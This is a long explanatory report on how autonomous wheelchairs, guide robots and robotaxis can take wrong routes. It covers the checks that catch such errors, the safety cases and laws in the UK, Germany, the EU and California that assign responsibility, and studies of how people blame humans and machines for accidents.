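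Each policy also specifies how confident the system must be in its sensor readings. The software takes several readings in quick succession, and the more they differ, the lower the confidence. Engineers set the required confidence level according to how much harm the hazard could do.

Together, the policies form the Safety Protection System, which sits between the robot's controllers and its motors. All the policies run at once. A controller's command to drive forward has no effect if any active policy forbids forward motion. Forward and reverse count as separate movements, so the robot can still back away from a table it must not approach. If one policy requires "slow" and another "stop", the robot stops. The control software can then read which policies are active and switch to another behaviour, such as going around the obstruction.

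The researchers tested the system on a simulated robot that collected parts, inspected them and sorted the good and bad ones onto separate conveyors. The hazard analysis had produced 22 policies for this job. While the robot stood at a table 72 seconds into a run, the researchers injected a command to drive forward, and the system suppressed it. In a separate test with one ultrasonic distance sensor, they injected two false readings 50 milliseconds apart in one run and a total sensor failure in another. Both times the confidence level fell below 0.7, the threshold for triggering the policy that stops forward motion.

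The system caught every fault, but the rules already covered these faults, and Woodman and colleagues acknowledge that the result at the table was to be expected. They didn't measure how often the system stops a robot needlessly or misses a hazard. Their paper also shows how easily a rule can go wrong. According to the text, the robot stops if the obstacle is too close *or* the confidence is too low, but the printed rule stops the robot only if the obstacle is close *and* the confidence is high. This is probably a slip in the write-up, but a robot using the printed rule would ignore a failed sensor.

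A veto also takes time. When a person stepped in front of the robot, the system needed 218 milliseconds on average to restrict the motors. In that time, the robot would travel about 3 centimetres at its top speed of 0.15 metres per second, and the hospital wheelchair would travel about 22 centimetres at 1 metre per second.

The 22 policies cover fire, collisions, wet floors, sudden drops and a spoken "stop", among other things, but none covers the destination. If a fault had sent the robot to the wrong conveyor while it was carrying a defective part, the robot could have driven there without violating any policy.

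### A wheelchair that has to obey

In *Safety in Robotics*, Lankenau, Meyer and Krieg-Brückner list two safety requirements for the Bremen autonomous wheelchair of the late 1990s: it must avoid collisions, and it must execute the user's commands. The second comes closer to covering the destination. They count availability as part of safety, which makes sense for someone who can't walk away from a chair that won't move. Woodman and colleagues' system instead stops the robot after any error or unexpected event, even if this delays its work.

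Röfer and Lankenau's *Architecture and Applications of the Bremen Autonomous Wheelchair* describes a safety module that sits beneath all the chair's other functions, including route navigation. It intervenes at the last possible moment, and a separate module slows the chair much earlier so that emergency stops are seldom needed. The safety module keeps a map of nearby obstacles with 120 by 120 cells, each 3 centimetres wide, covering a square 3.6 metres on each side. That is enough to avoid a door frame, but the corridor to the X-ray department looks the same on this map as the corridor to a loading bay.

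The designers listed falls as a hazard, but dealt with them by requiring that the chair's surroundings have no stairs. The module guaranteed freedom from collisions only where such requirements were met. A chair that plans its own route could take a wrong one into a place that doesn't meet them, where the guarantee would not apply.

Software could check the second requirement in different ways, depending on the command. If the user pushes a joystick to the left, the software can detect within a fraction of a second whether the chair is turning left. If the command is "take me to X-ray", the software needs the location of X-ray and has to check whether the chair is getting there.

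### Why collision avoidance misses a wrong route

Suppose the hospital wheelchair spends a minute in the service corridor that now ends in stairs. If its reactive layer checks for obstacles every 32 milliseconds, the cycle time of the Bremen chair, it will make about 1,900 checks in that minute, and all of them can correctly show a clear path. Faster or more accurate checks wouldn't help, because the corridor is clear until the stairs. A drop sensor might then prevent a fall, but nothing in the reactive layer would have stopped the chair from taking this route.

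Checking both the planner and the motors can still miss a wrong route. *RTAMT* (2025), a paper on software that monitors robots while they run, sets a formal requirement for each. The planned path must keep a minimum distance from other objects, and the robot must stay close to that path. In one experiment, the researchers gave the planner wrong waypoints, and the robot hit a desk. If the wrong waypoints had led through an empty corridor to the wrong room, the robot would have met both requirements.

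In *Online Risk Assessment for Safe Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Voos and Ertle separate the physical risk of a collision from the "deliberative risk" of a bad decision. A robot that brings a patient medicine may move slowly enough to hurt nobody and still bring the wrong box. In their design, the reactive layer handles physical risk and the planning layer handles deliberative risk. During a test, the robot had to fetch a yellow box, and its estimate of the deliberative risk fell as better light made it more certain that the box was yellow. That certainty helps only if the yellow box contains the right medicine. Similarly, a robot can be just as certain of its route when someone has entered the wrong destination.

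### Four checks on the route

Catching a wrong route therefore takes checks that use information about the whole trip. The simplest check uses forbidden zones, which hospital staff mark on a map as areas the chair may never enter. The software rejects any route that crosses one. *EvoPlan* (2026) describes a robot that makes this type of check before it moves. Its software expands each step of the plan into waypoints and tests them against a set of constraints. If a step fails, the robot keeps the earlier steps and replans the rest.

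The software should also check the chair's position against the zones during the trip, with a margin for localisation error. If the position may be off by 2 metres, the chair needs half a metre to stop and it travels another 22 centimetres before the veto takes effect, the zone must begin at least 2.72 metres before the stairs. No margin is wide enough if the software places the chair on the wrong floor. A list of forbidden zones can also be out of date, and nobody had added the new stairs to this one. It would be safer to list the corridors that staff have inspected and forbid all others. The service corridor would then be forbidden until staff had inspected it.

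A second position source can reveal a localisation error. For example, the chair could compare its usual laser-scanner estimate with one from radio beacons on the walls. If the scanner is normally accurate to half a metre and the beacons to 3 metres, a difference of more than 3.5 metres means at least one is faulty. This check would usually expose an error of one floor or one wing, but not one of a metre or two near a stairwell. The sources must be independent. Woodman and colleagues warn that if the controller and the safety layer share a speed sensor that reads too low, the robot can speed up without triggering the limit. The position alarm on the Royal Majesty failed for a similar reason.

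Another check is whether the remaining distance to the destination keeps falling. *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* (2025) describes monitors outside the planner that detect when an action is stuck, failing or taking too long, then halt the robot and plan again. A distance check does the same for a whole trip.

Suppose the wheelchair meets a blocked door 40 metres from X-ray. In one case, it goes back 20 metres and takes a parallel 70-metre corridor to X-ray. In the other, it keeps going back and forth between this door and a second blocked door, which is 30 metres from the first and 50 metres from X-ray, because it doesn't store each blockage for long enough. The table shows the shortest distance to X-ray on a map with every door open.

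| Seconds after the first blocked door | Legitimate detour (metres) | Endless detour (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 60 | 60 |
| 30 | 60 | 50 |
| 40 | 50 | 60 |
| 50 | 40 | 50 |
| 60 | 30 | 40 |

If the software raises an alarm whenever the chair goes 30 seconds without reaching a new shortest distance to its destination, it will flag both trips, although only the endless detour is a real error. At that moment the endless detour looks like the better trip, with 50 metres left against 60. With a limit of 60 seconds, only the endless detour triggers an alarm, but by then the chair has travelled 60 metres needlessly. Avoiding a false alarm on a longer valid detour would require an even longer limit.

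The planner's own figure for the remaining distance would be a poor substitute, because it falls almost all the time even in the endless detour. It falls from 80 metres to 50 on the way to the second door, jumps to 70, and falls to 40 on the way back. The test also needs a destination. *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance* (2026) points out that progress monitors for robots with a goal don't easily extend to robots on endless patrol, and the same probably applies to an empty robotaxi that cruises between rides.

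The most useful check for the outdated map is an independent comparison of the route with current closures. In the six-junction town, the checker would look up A–B, B–C and C–F in a list of closed roads, find B–C and reject the route, without needing to search for a better one. The US Department of Transportation's Work Zone Data Exchange makes closures and detours available in a form software can read, but Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues note in *When Stopping Fails* (2026) that its coverage is limited because it depends on local authorities taking part. The checker should repeat the comparison during the trip, since a road may close after the car sets off.

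### What happens without a check in advance

*Tolerance of Design Faults* describes an experiment at LAAS that suggests how much such a check might help. Powell, Arlat and colleagues gave a simulated planetary rover two planners with different models of its job, one describing positions with coordinates and the other with named places. If a plan failed, the system switched planners. They put 28 different faults into the first model and tested each one three times in each of 16 combinations of terrain and mission.

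The second planner reduced failed missions by 41% on the three easier terrains, and by 29% across all four. But the rover still did worse than one with a single fault-free planner. The system detected a bad plan only after the rover had failed to carry it out, and by then some of the rover's goals could be out of reach. Powell and colleagues had proposed a "plan analyzer" to test plans in advance but didn't build one, because its design was a research topic in its own right.

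They also decided against comparing the two planners' results, since good plans can look very different. In the six-junction town, one sound planner might produce A–D–E–F and another A–B–E–F, which takes a minute longer. This difference would not show that either route was wrong. A checker should therefore test the proposed route itself, as the closure list does, rather than compare it with an alternative route.

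### What the checks miss

The checks complement each other, because each depends on different information.

| Route error | Forbidden zones | Second position source | Distance test | Comparison with current closures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong destination | Only if it lies in a zone | No | No | No |
| Endless detour | No | No | Yes, after a delay | If the list includes the blocked doors |
| Outdated map | If the zones are newer than the map | No | Only once the vehicle is stuck | If the list is newer than the map |
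| Wrong cost, such as a steep ramp | If the ramp is in a zone | No | No | No |
| Localisation error | Unreliable | Yes, if the error is large | Sometimes | No |
| Flooded road | If someone adds it in time | No | No | If someone reports it in time |

A wrong destination passes nearly all of a layered controller's checks. If a robot's speech recognition turns "room 15" into "room 50", the route to room 50 may be open, the robot's position estimate correct and the remaining distance shrinking. Software can catch the mistake only by comparing the destination with another record of where the passenger wants to go. A hospital often has one in its appointment system, which lists the patient's name, time and room, but a robotaxi company usually has only what the passenger typed.

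A checker that uses the planner's map cannot catch closures missing from that map. Suppose the map lacks 1 closure in 100 and a separate list lacks 1 in 10. If the checker uses the separate list and the gaps are independent, only 1 closure in 1,000 gets past both the planner and the checker. If the checker uses the planner's map, 1 in 100 still does. In practice, the separate list will help somewhat less than this, because a closure that nobody reports will be missing from both.

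### After the alarm

An alarm lets the system act on a route error that would otherwise go undetected, but the right response depends on what the alarm is about.

If another route exists, the software can usually plan again. EvoPlan's robot marks the route as blocked and removes that link before it looks for another way. This would also stop an endless detour, provided the software keeps the first door marked as blocked until someone opens it. *NavGPT-3* (2026) timed such repairs on a Go2, a four-legged robot. When the robot stopped during planning, a repair took 12.8 or 11.5 seconds, depending on how the software handled warnings. When it kept moving, the times fell to 9.6 and 7.9 seconds. A wheelchair moving at 1 metre per second would travel 8 to 10 metres during such a repair. Moving while planning is sensible on a slow detour but not in a corridor that may end in stairs.

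If the alarm is about the destination, the vehicle should ask the passenger, who can answer "Are you going to X-ray?" in a few seconds. If the alarm is about a possible closure, the vehicle should contact remote staff, provided they have newer information than the planner.

Schrick, Hinckeldeyn and colleagues (2025) argue in *A microservice based control architecture for mobile robots in safety-critical applications* that an instant stop isn't enough when the way ahead may be dangerous, because the robot must also assess the situation and choose what to do next. Their requirements for a delivery robot on German streets include a gentle stop at any moment and a way for an operator to override the software.

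When an automated road vehicle can't continue safely, it enters a minimal risk condition, usually a stop. This reduces the risk of a collision, but Tandon and colleagues collected cases in which the stop itself caused problems. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. During severe weather in Austin, several cars pulled over where they partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In 2026, a robotaxi reportedly stopped in the road near a mass shooting in Austin and obstructed an ambulance responding to it. A food delivery robot also blocked a fire engine in Hollywood.

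The collection shows that the safety of a stop depends on where the vehicle is and who needs to get past. A wheelchair that halts in the doorway of an emergency department may be in nobody's way at three in the morning but block a patient's bed an hour later. The collection can't show how often stopping does harm, because it includes only stops that went badly, and nobody reports the collisions that a stop prevented.

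Most wrong routes don't require an immediate stop. If the checker in the six-junction town detects the closure when the car is a minute out of A, the car still has three minutes of open road before B, where it can turn toward E. Stopping before B would block a good road because another is closed. It makes sense only if the next stretch may itself be dangerous, as with flood water, and even then the car should try to stop where other vehicles can pass.

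How a car responds to a closure matters even more when a whole fleet uses the same closure list. If a clerk marks the wrong street as closed, cars that replan will take a slightly longer route, but cars that stop will stop together on the same street, as they did in North Beach.

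## How do safety cases and laws assign responsibility for a wrong route?

A hospital that fits its wheelchairs with edge sensors, closure lists and alarms still needs a reason to believe that these will keep passengers from harm, and someone to be responsible if they don't. Engineers set out the reason in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The evidence comes from measurements, tests and inspections, and the argument connects this evidence to the manufacturer's claim. Suppose a chair stopped at 990 of 1,000 step edges in a laboratory. That result supports a claim about the hospital only if the hospital's steps are like the laboratory's, and the manufacturer has to explain in the safety case why they are.

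### Two safety cases for one wheelchair

The claim "a wrong route will be corrected before harm" can't be tested until it has numbers. In the earlier example of the autonomous wheelchair, whose map shows a ramp where the hospital has built stairs, 10 trips a year led to the top of the stairs, and the edge sensor stopped the chair 99% of the time. If the hospital will accept no more than one fall in 30 years, the manufacturer could try to meet this target by relying either on passengers or on automatic checks and staff.

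| | Relying on the passenger | Relying on automatic checks and staff |
|---|---|---|
| What prevents a fall | The edge sensor, or the passenger if it fails | A check of the route against a closure list, then the edge sensor |
| Crucial assumption | 70% of passengers press stop in time | The list catches 90% of routes to the stairs |
| Evidence about equipment | Tests of the sensor, brakes and stop button | Tests of the sensor, brakes and route checker |
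| Evidence about people | Trials with passengers who don't expect an error | Records of how soon staff report building work, and drills to time how fast they reach a stopped chair |
| Expected falls | One in 33 years | One in 100 years |

Both versions meet the target in the calculations, but each depends on an invented figure. If only 20% of passengers press stop in time, there will be a fall about every 12 years, which misses the target. If the closure list catches only 60% of the routes to the stairs, there will be a fall about every 25 years, which also misses it.

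The hospital can check the figure for the closure list much more easily, by running thousands of simulated trips overnight with closures planted in the building and no passengers. This version still depends on people, because somebody has to report the new stairs. But the hospital can stop builders from starting work until they report them, and it has no similar way to keep passengers awake.

"The passenger can press stop" sounds like a fact about the chair, but it combines several claims. An engineer can demonstrate in an afternoon that the button works. Whether passengers would get through all four steps, from noticing the error to acting in time, is an assumption about how people behave. The manufacturer has to test it on people like the hospital's patients, in the same kind of unannounced trial that a favourable avoidance rating would need. To be reasonably sure that more than 70% would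 stop the chair in time, at least 26 out of 30 passengers in the trial would have to do so. (If the true rate were 70%, a result that good would occur only about 3% of the time.)

After a poor result, the manufacturer would still keep the button but would stop counting on it in the safety case. UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous vehicles and similar products, follows the same principle. A manufacturer that counts people's actions as reducing a risk has to identify those actions and justify the claim that people will take them.

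Safety cases also raise a question of fairness, because the people who bear a risk are often not the ones who decide whether it is acceptable (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*). With a driverless car, engineers decide whether the risk to occupants and other road users is acceptable. A safety case that relies on the passenger also gives them the job of reducing that risk, usually without asking them.

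### What the chair believes and what is there

SACE is a method from the University of York for building safety cases for autonomous systems. For each decision the machine makes, engineers list what is really there, what the machine registers as being there, and what it could do. Here is how that might look when the wheelchair reaches the service corridor.

| At the end of the corridor | What the chair believes | What it does | Result |
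|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs | Stairs | Takes another corridor | Safe |
| Stairs | Stairs | Enters anyway | Possible fall |
| Stairs | Ramp | Enters | Possible fall |
| Ramp | Stairs | Takes another corridor | Safe, but late |
| Ramp | Ramp | Enters | Safe |

A fall can happen because the chair fails to follow a correct map or because it follows a wrong one. Testing the planning software would show whether it avoids the stairs on its map, but not whether the map is missing stairs. For wrong maps, Hawkins and colleagues suggest the guideword "erroneous but credible", which serves the same purpose as the subtle wrong values in SHARD.

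The guidance also lists problems that can arise if the safety case relies on a person taking over. One is the time needed to regain control. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers needed around 35 seconds to stabilize an automated car's steering after taking over, and a car at 30 mph travels about 0.3 miles in that time. Someone who only has to press a stop button needs less time, but still has to understand what is happening. Another problem is confusion over whether the person or the machine is in charge.

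A person may also override a machine that is right. This matters especially in route planning, because most surprising turns are legitimate detours. A safety case that counts the errors passengers correct should also count the good trips they interrupt, and show that the chair is still in a safe place when someone stops it needlessly. Safety engineers have worried about the human's role since at least 2009, when Alexander, Herbert and Kelly published *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*.

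### Outside the intended environment

A safety case applies only to a stated environment, and a wrong route can take the machine outside it. Under SACE, the manufacturer therefore argues separately that the machine is safe inside its intended environment and that it stays safe enough if it leaves. The second argument needs evidence that the machine recognises when it is leaving, has a plan for what to do outside, and can cross the boundary safely.

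Recognising the boundary of its intended environment is the hard part for a route planner. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that can drive itself only on motorways and is diverted onto a minor road after an accident. The car must detect that it isn't meant to use that road. In the hospital, building work can put a corridor outside the boundary. If the safety case covers only corridors without stairs, the service corridor has been outside the intended environment since the builders finished, and the chair has no way to detect this.

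When a machine can't sense a boundary directly, engineers may use something it can measure instead. One car in the guidance uses the setting of its automatic windscreen wipers to judge whether the rain is too heavy. The hospital could similarly use inspection dates, and have the chair treat any corridor that nobody has inspected for a week as outside its environment. This would cause some needless detours, but it would limit how long new stairs could go unnoticed.

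### A guide robot's safety case

A careful safety case can leave out wrong routes. *Safety and Verification for a Mobile Guide Robot* (Aitken, McAree and colleagues, 2015) outlines the early stages of a safety case for ROBO-GUIDE, a robot that leads people around a building and gets passers-by to help it use the lift. The robot is only 45 centimetres tall, so the team concentrated on the danger of people tripping over it.

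The safety case is a diagram with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and evidence at the bottom. The main claim is that the robot is safe around people who may not know it is there. The supporting argument is that the team has found and dealt with every hazard, and the diagram records the assumption that the search for hazards succeeded. The required evidence includes proof that the sensors detect obstacles, that the map marks busy places such as office doorways, and that the robot avoids waiting there where possible.

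The manual forbids riding on the robot, but someone might try. In this case, Aitken and colleagues call for a weight sensor on top of the robot, which keeps it still if it is overloaded, instead of trusting people to follow the rule.

The only requirements about arriving at the right place are in a separate list of performance requirements, which the team included because a robot that parked in a corner forever would be safe but useless. One of them requires a robot in the lift to eventually be on the correct floor, which it could satisfy even if it took a visitor to every wrong floor first.

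Treating the wrong floor as poor performance is reasonable in an office building, where a visitor can usually ask the way, but not in a hospital if the visitor is blind or has dementia. The safety case would then need a stricter requirement, such as never leading anyone out of the lift on the wrong floor. A mathematical proof that the robot meets this requirement would cover its decisions but not whether its beliefs are true. One of ROBO-GUIDE's safety requirements is that it must not move if it *believes* someone is riding it. Similarly, a robot that wrongly believes it is on the third floor could make decisions consistent with the stricter requirement and still lead a patient out on the second.

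### The control room as a second barrier

A safety case for a robotaxi fleet may rely on control room staff. *Safety Hazard Identification for Autonomous Driving Systems Fleet Operations* (Correa-Jullian, McCullough and colleagues, 2022) treats the car's software as the first safety barrier and a remote operator as the second. If the software does not detect that the car needs to stop or change course, or gets this wrong, the operator is supposed to send the right command, provided there is time.

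The researchers then drew a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes. The failure at the top is that the operator doesn't recognise the need to act or doesn't plan the right response. The connection may have failed without anyone realising, or the operator may misjudge the car's situation or not follow the procedure. The car may also send information that doesn't reveal the problem, because it hasn't detected a fault in its perception system.

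The study gives no probabilities, but invented ones show how the tree works. Suppose the connection fails unnoticed 1% of the time, the car's information hides the problem 20% of the time, and the operator misjudges the situation 10% of the time and makes a procedural mistake 5% of the time. The operator succeeds only if none of these happens, which is 0.99 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 68%. Perfect training would raise this to only 79%, because it can't prevent connection failures or reveal problems that the car's information hides.

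For an outdated map, the share of hidden problems may be close to 100%, since the car's status shows it exactly on its route. The study also assumes that operators supervise the cars, but Waymo's agents mostly answer requests, so the second barrier may not exist for an error that the software hasn't detected. A company that wants credit for that barrier has to show that someone is watching for such errors.

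Correa-Jullian and colleagues analyzed these failures only for trips without passengers. For trips with a passenger, they describe an emergency stop request that brings the car to a stable stop and connects the passenger with an operator. The operator can then let the trip continue if the passenger agrees. Agreement between the passenger and operator is a weaker check if both rely on the same display.

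Suppose that the display shows signs of an error in 40 out of 100 wrong routes, and that the passenger and the operator each catch three quarters of those, or 30. Together they catch only 37 or 38, because neither can catch the 60 errors that the display doesn't show. If their failures were independent across all 100 routes, they would catch 51. Adding more people to watch the same display could not bring the total above 40. Giving the operator a current closure list that the passenger's screen doesn't use would raise that limit.

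### What the law requires

A safety case shows who is supposed to prevent harm, but it doesn't make anyone legally responsible. None of the following rules and proposals gives an ordinary passenger a duty to monitor the route. They differ in who must deal with problems and whether that person must also look for them.

| Rules | Who has to deal with a problem on a driverless trip | Passenger's duty to monitor |
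|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | A licensed operator | None |
| German Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021 | The vehicle's keeper, through a technical supervisor | None |
| EU Regulation 2023/1230, on machinery | A supervisor, using functions the manufacturer must provide | None |
| California's rules of 2026 | The manufacturer that holds the permit, and its remote staff | None |
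| US federal proposals | The company | None proposed |

The United Kingdom came closest to requiring someone to look for errors. Under the 2024 Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately, so a car that needed its passenger to watch the road would not count as self-driving. When nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. An operator that waited for its cars to signal for help might struggle to show that it was detecting problems.

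The Act gives a separate legal status, "user-in-charge", to the person in the driving position of a car that may hand back control. That person is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself and doesn't have to monitor it, but must take over when the car issues a demand to do so. The car won't issue that demand for a wrong route it hasn't detected. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027 and to issue permits for pilot services before then.

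Hawkins and colleagues describe how hard it was to agree on a safety standard for self-driving cars. When the Law Commission asked the public whether a self-driving car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer than the average driver, no answer won a majority. Parliament chose careful and competent human drivers as the benchmark for the Act's safety principles. This benchmark helps with the closed road in the six-junction town, where a careful driver would stop at the barrier, but it is less useful for a trip to the wrong hospital, which a careful driver could also make if a passenger gave the wrong address.

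Germany requires autonomous vehicles to have a technical supervisor, a person who can switch off the autonomous driving and approve manoeuvres remotely. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle constantly, but must assess a manoeuvre when the vehicle proposes one, switch off the system when the vehicle signals the need, and contact the passengers when the vehicle has put itself into a minimal risk condition. All these duties begin with a signal from the vehicle, so a supervisor could comply with the law without ever looking at a route error that the vehicle hasn't detected.

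The EU regulation on machinery will apply from 20 January 2027. It covers mobile machines but not ordinary road vehicles, so it could apply to an indoor passenger cart. A wheelchair for disabled patients would also have to meet the rules for medical devices. Where relevant, an autonomous machine must have a supervisory function that sends information and alerts to a remote supervisor. The supervisor must be able to see the machine's movement and position accurately, and the machine must not run if the function is inactive. The function must not let the supervisor do anything except start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position. A hospital porter supervising an autonomous wheelchair could therefore use it to stop the chair before a staircase, but not to send the chair to X-ray by a different route.

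### California and the federal proposals

California adopted new rules in April 2026 and is phasing them in. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, by the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), requires a manufacturer to describe its safety case when it applies for a permit, and lets the department consult outside experts. The safety case must cover cybersecurity, operations and artificial intelligence, as well as harm from faults and harm from a design that works as intended. Harm from an outdated map ought to fall into the last category. The manufacturer must also certify that its vehicles can't drive themselves outside their stated environment, so the SACE boundary problem is also a legal one.

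The rules on evidence are weaker for routes. For a car that needs no driver, the manufacturer must report its test mileage, collisions, certain braking events, and occasions when a vehicle became immobilised. If a car drove to the wrong hospital without any of these events, the report would include only the trip's mileage. Most applicants must have tested for at least 50,000 miles, which is 10,000 trips if the average trip is 5 miles. That is enough to reveal an error that happens once in 1,000 trips, but quite possibly not one that happens once in 10,000.

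California defines an autonomous vehicle as one that can perform the dynamic driving task without a person controlling or monitoring it. For cars that may need someone to take over, the rules define a "fallback-ready user", who sits in the driver's seat and must be receptive to a request to intervene or an evident failure. A robotaxi passenger in the back seat is neither a driver nor a fallback-ready user. But the dynamic driving task excludes choosing the destination and route, so the definition of an autonomous vehicle doesn't settle who should check them.

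One part of the rules deals directly with where cars go. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, emergency officials can mark an area electronically, and the manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes. The manufacturer must also answer their calls within 30 seconds. In the six-junction town, the trip from A to B takes four minutes, so if firefighters closed B–C as the car left A, the instruction should arrive in time. This power is for emergencies, so it doesn't cover planned roadworks.

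The California DMV can punish a company without banning it. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the DMV's summary, lists limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather among the department's powers. The department could use these limits to keep a fleet off freeways until the company had shown that its cars recognise ramp closures.

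Most of the relevant federal rules are still proposals. Senator Markey's office (2026) announced in March that he was working on a bill about remote assistance. It would set standards for staff location, staff qualifications and signal delay, and would require companies to report more. There was no sign by early December that he had introduced it. The reporting could reveal how often staff help, which the companies have not disclosed. But none of the announced standards would require anyone to check a car that hasn't sent a request for help.

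A bill by Kevin Mullin, a California congressman, relates more closely to routes. It would create standard procedures for companies whose cars meet emergency crews at fires, crashes and road closures, according to Maxwell (2026) in *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*.

Another bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, might prevent California from enforcing some of its requirements if it became law. In January, two members of Congress published a draft that would override state restrictions on autonomous vehicles, set up a national crash database and stop state agencies from demanding reports that duplicate it, according to FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking*. Congressman Latta later introduced the bill, according to his office's notice, *Latta Introduces Legislation to Safeguard Autonomous Vehicles*.

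According to CBS News' *Tesla and Waymo executives defend the safety of self-driving cars*, law professor Bryant Walker Smith gave senators a simpler way to assign responsibility in February: "The companies that develop and deploy AVs are the drivers." On this view, a robotaxi passenger has no more duty to check the route than a passenger in an ordinary taxi. That seems right when the route is wrong because of a closure or an outdated map. But the passenger knows the destination best, so a company could fairly expect them to enter it correctly.

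### Blame for what nobody could prevent

A passenger with no legal duty may still be blamed for a wrong route. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people with little control over an automated system can absorb responsibility for its failures, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. This concern applies to any safety case that includes a stop button. If an autonomous wheelchair goes down a flight of stairs, the passenger may be blamed for not pressing the button.

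Experiments from when most automated cars still needed a driver support part of this worry. For *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), Awad, Levine and colleagues had people read short scenarios in which a car killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a standby driver who could override the main one, and either could be a person or a machine. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death.

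When the main driver was on a safe course and the standby driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian, participants blamed the standby driver, and it made no significant difference whether that driver was a person or a machine. But when both made a mistake, with the main driver heading for the pedestrian and the standby driver failing to step in, participants blamed the human more than the machine, by roughly 13 to 17 points on a 100-point scale.

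The presence of a human seems to have led participants to judge the machine less harshly. In one study, the car and its maker received an average rating of 76 when the car was fully autonomous and 60 when a human was supposed to be monitoring it, although the machine made the same mistake in both cases. Participants did not think the machine was less competent than the human, so low expectations don't explain the difference. In a third study, in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five, the difference between human and machine disappeared.

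Participants assigned some blame even to people in fully autonomous cars, who had no part in the driving. Awad and colleagues suggest that people may see getting into such a car as accepting some responsibility. They also worry that juries would be too lenient with manufacturers, and think national rules might work better than lawsuits.

*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers, even in situations that were hard for the cars. This is compatible with the earlier finding of leniency towards machines, because the cars in this study had no human sharing control. A manufacturer may be judged more harshly when its machine acts alone than when a person was there who might have stepped in.

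None of these experiments involved a wrong route, and a jury would hear far more evidence than a short story contains. But the pattern gives manufacturers a bad incentive, because adding a stop button and an instruction to watch the route might shift some of the blame to the passenger while doing little to prevent accidents.

Real cases suggest the same, though they are harder to interpret. After a Tesla driver died in 2016 while using Autopilot, a rumour spread that he had been watching a Harry Potter film. Awad and colleagues report that investigators found no evidence for it. In 2023, the safety driver of an Uber test car that had killed a pedestrian in Arizona pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors had found no basis for charging the company. The driver's job was to watch the road, and the driver had been looking at a phone, so the charge had some basis, but the case shows that a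 human supervisor can be prosecuted when the company is not.

Remote staff face the same risk. One agent wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals. Whether it is fair to blame the agent depends on what the picture showed and how long the agent had to look at it. For every disputed trip, companies could keep a record of what was on the passenger's or agent's screen, what that person could see, what they were able to do, and how many seconds they had. For the passenger in the six-junction town, the record would show that the car was exactly on its displayed route until the barrier came into view, and that the passenger then had about seven seconds to respond.
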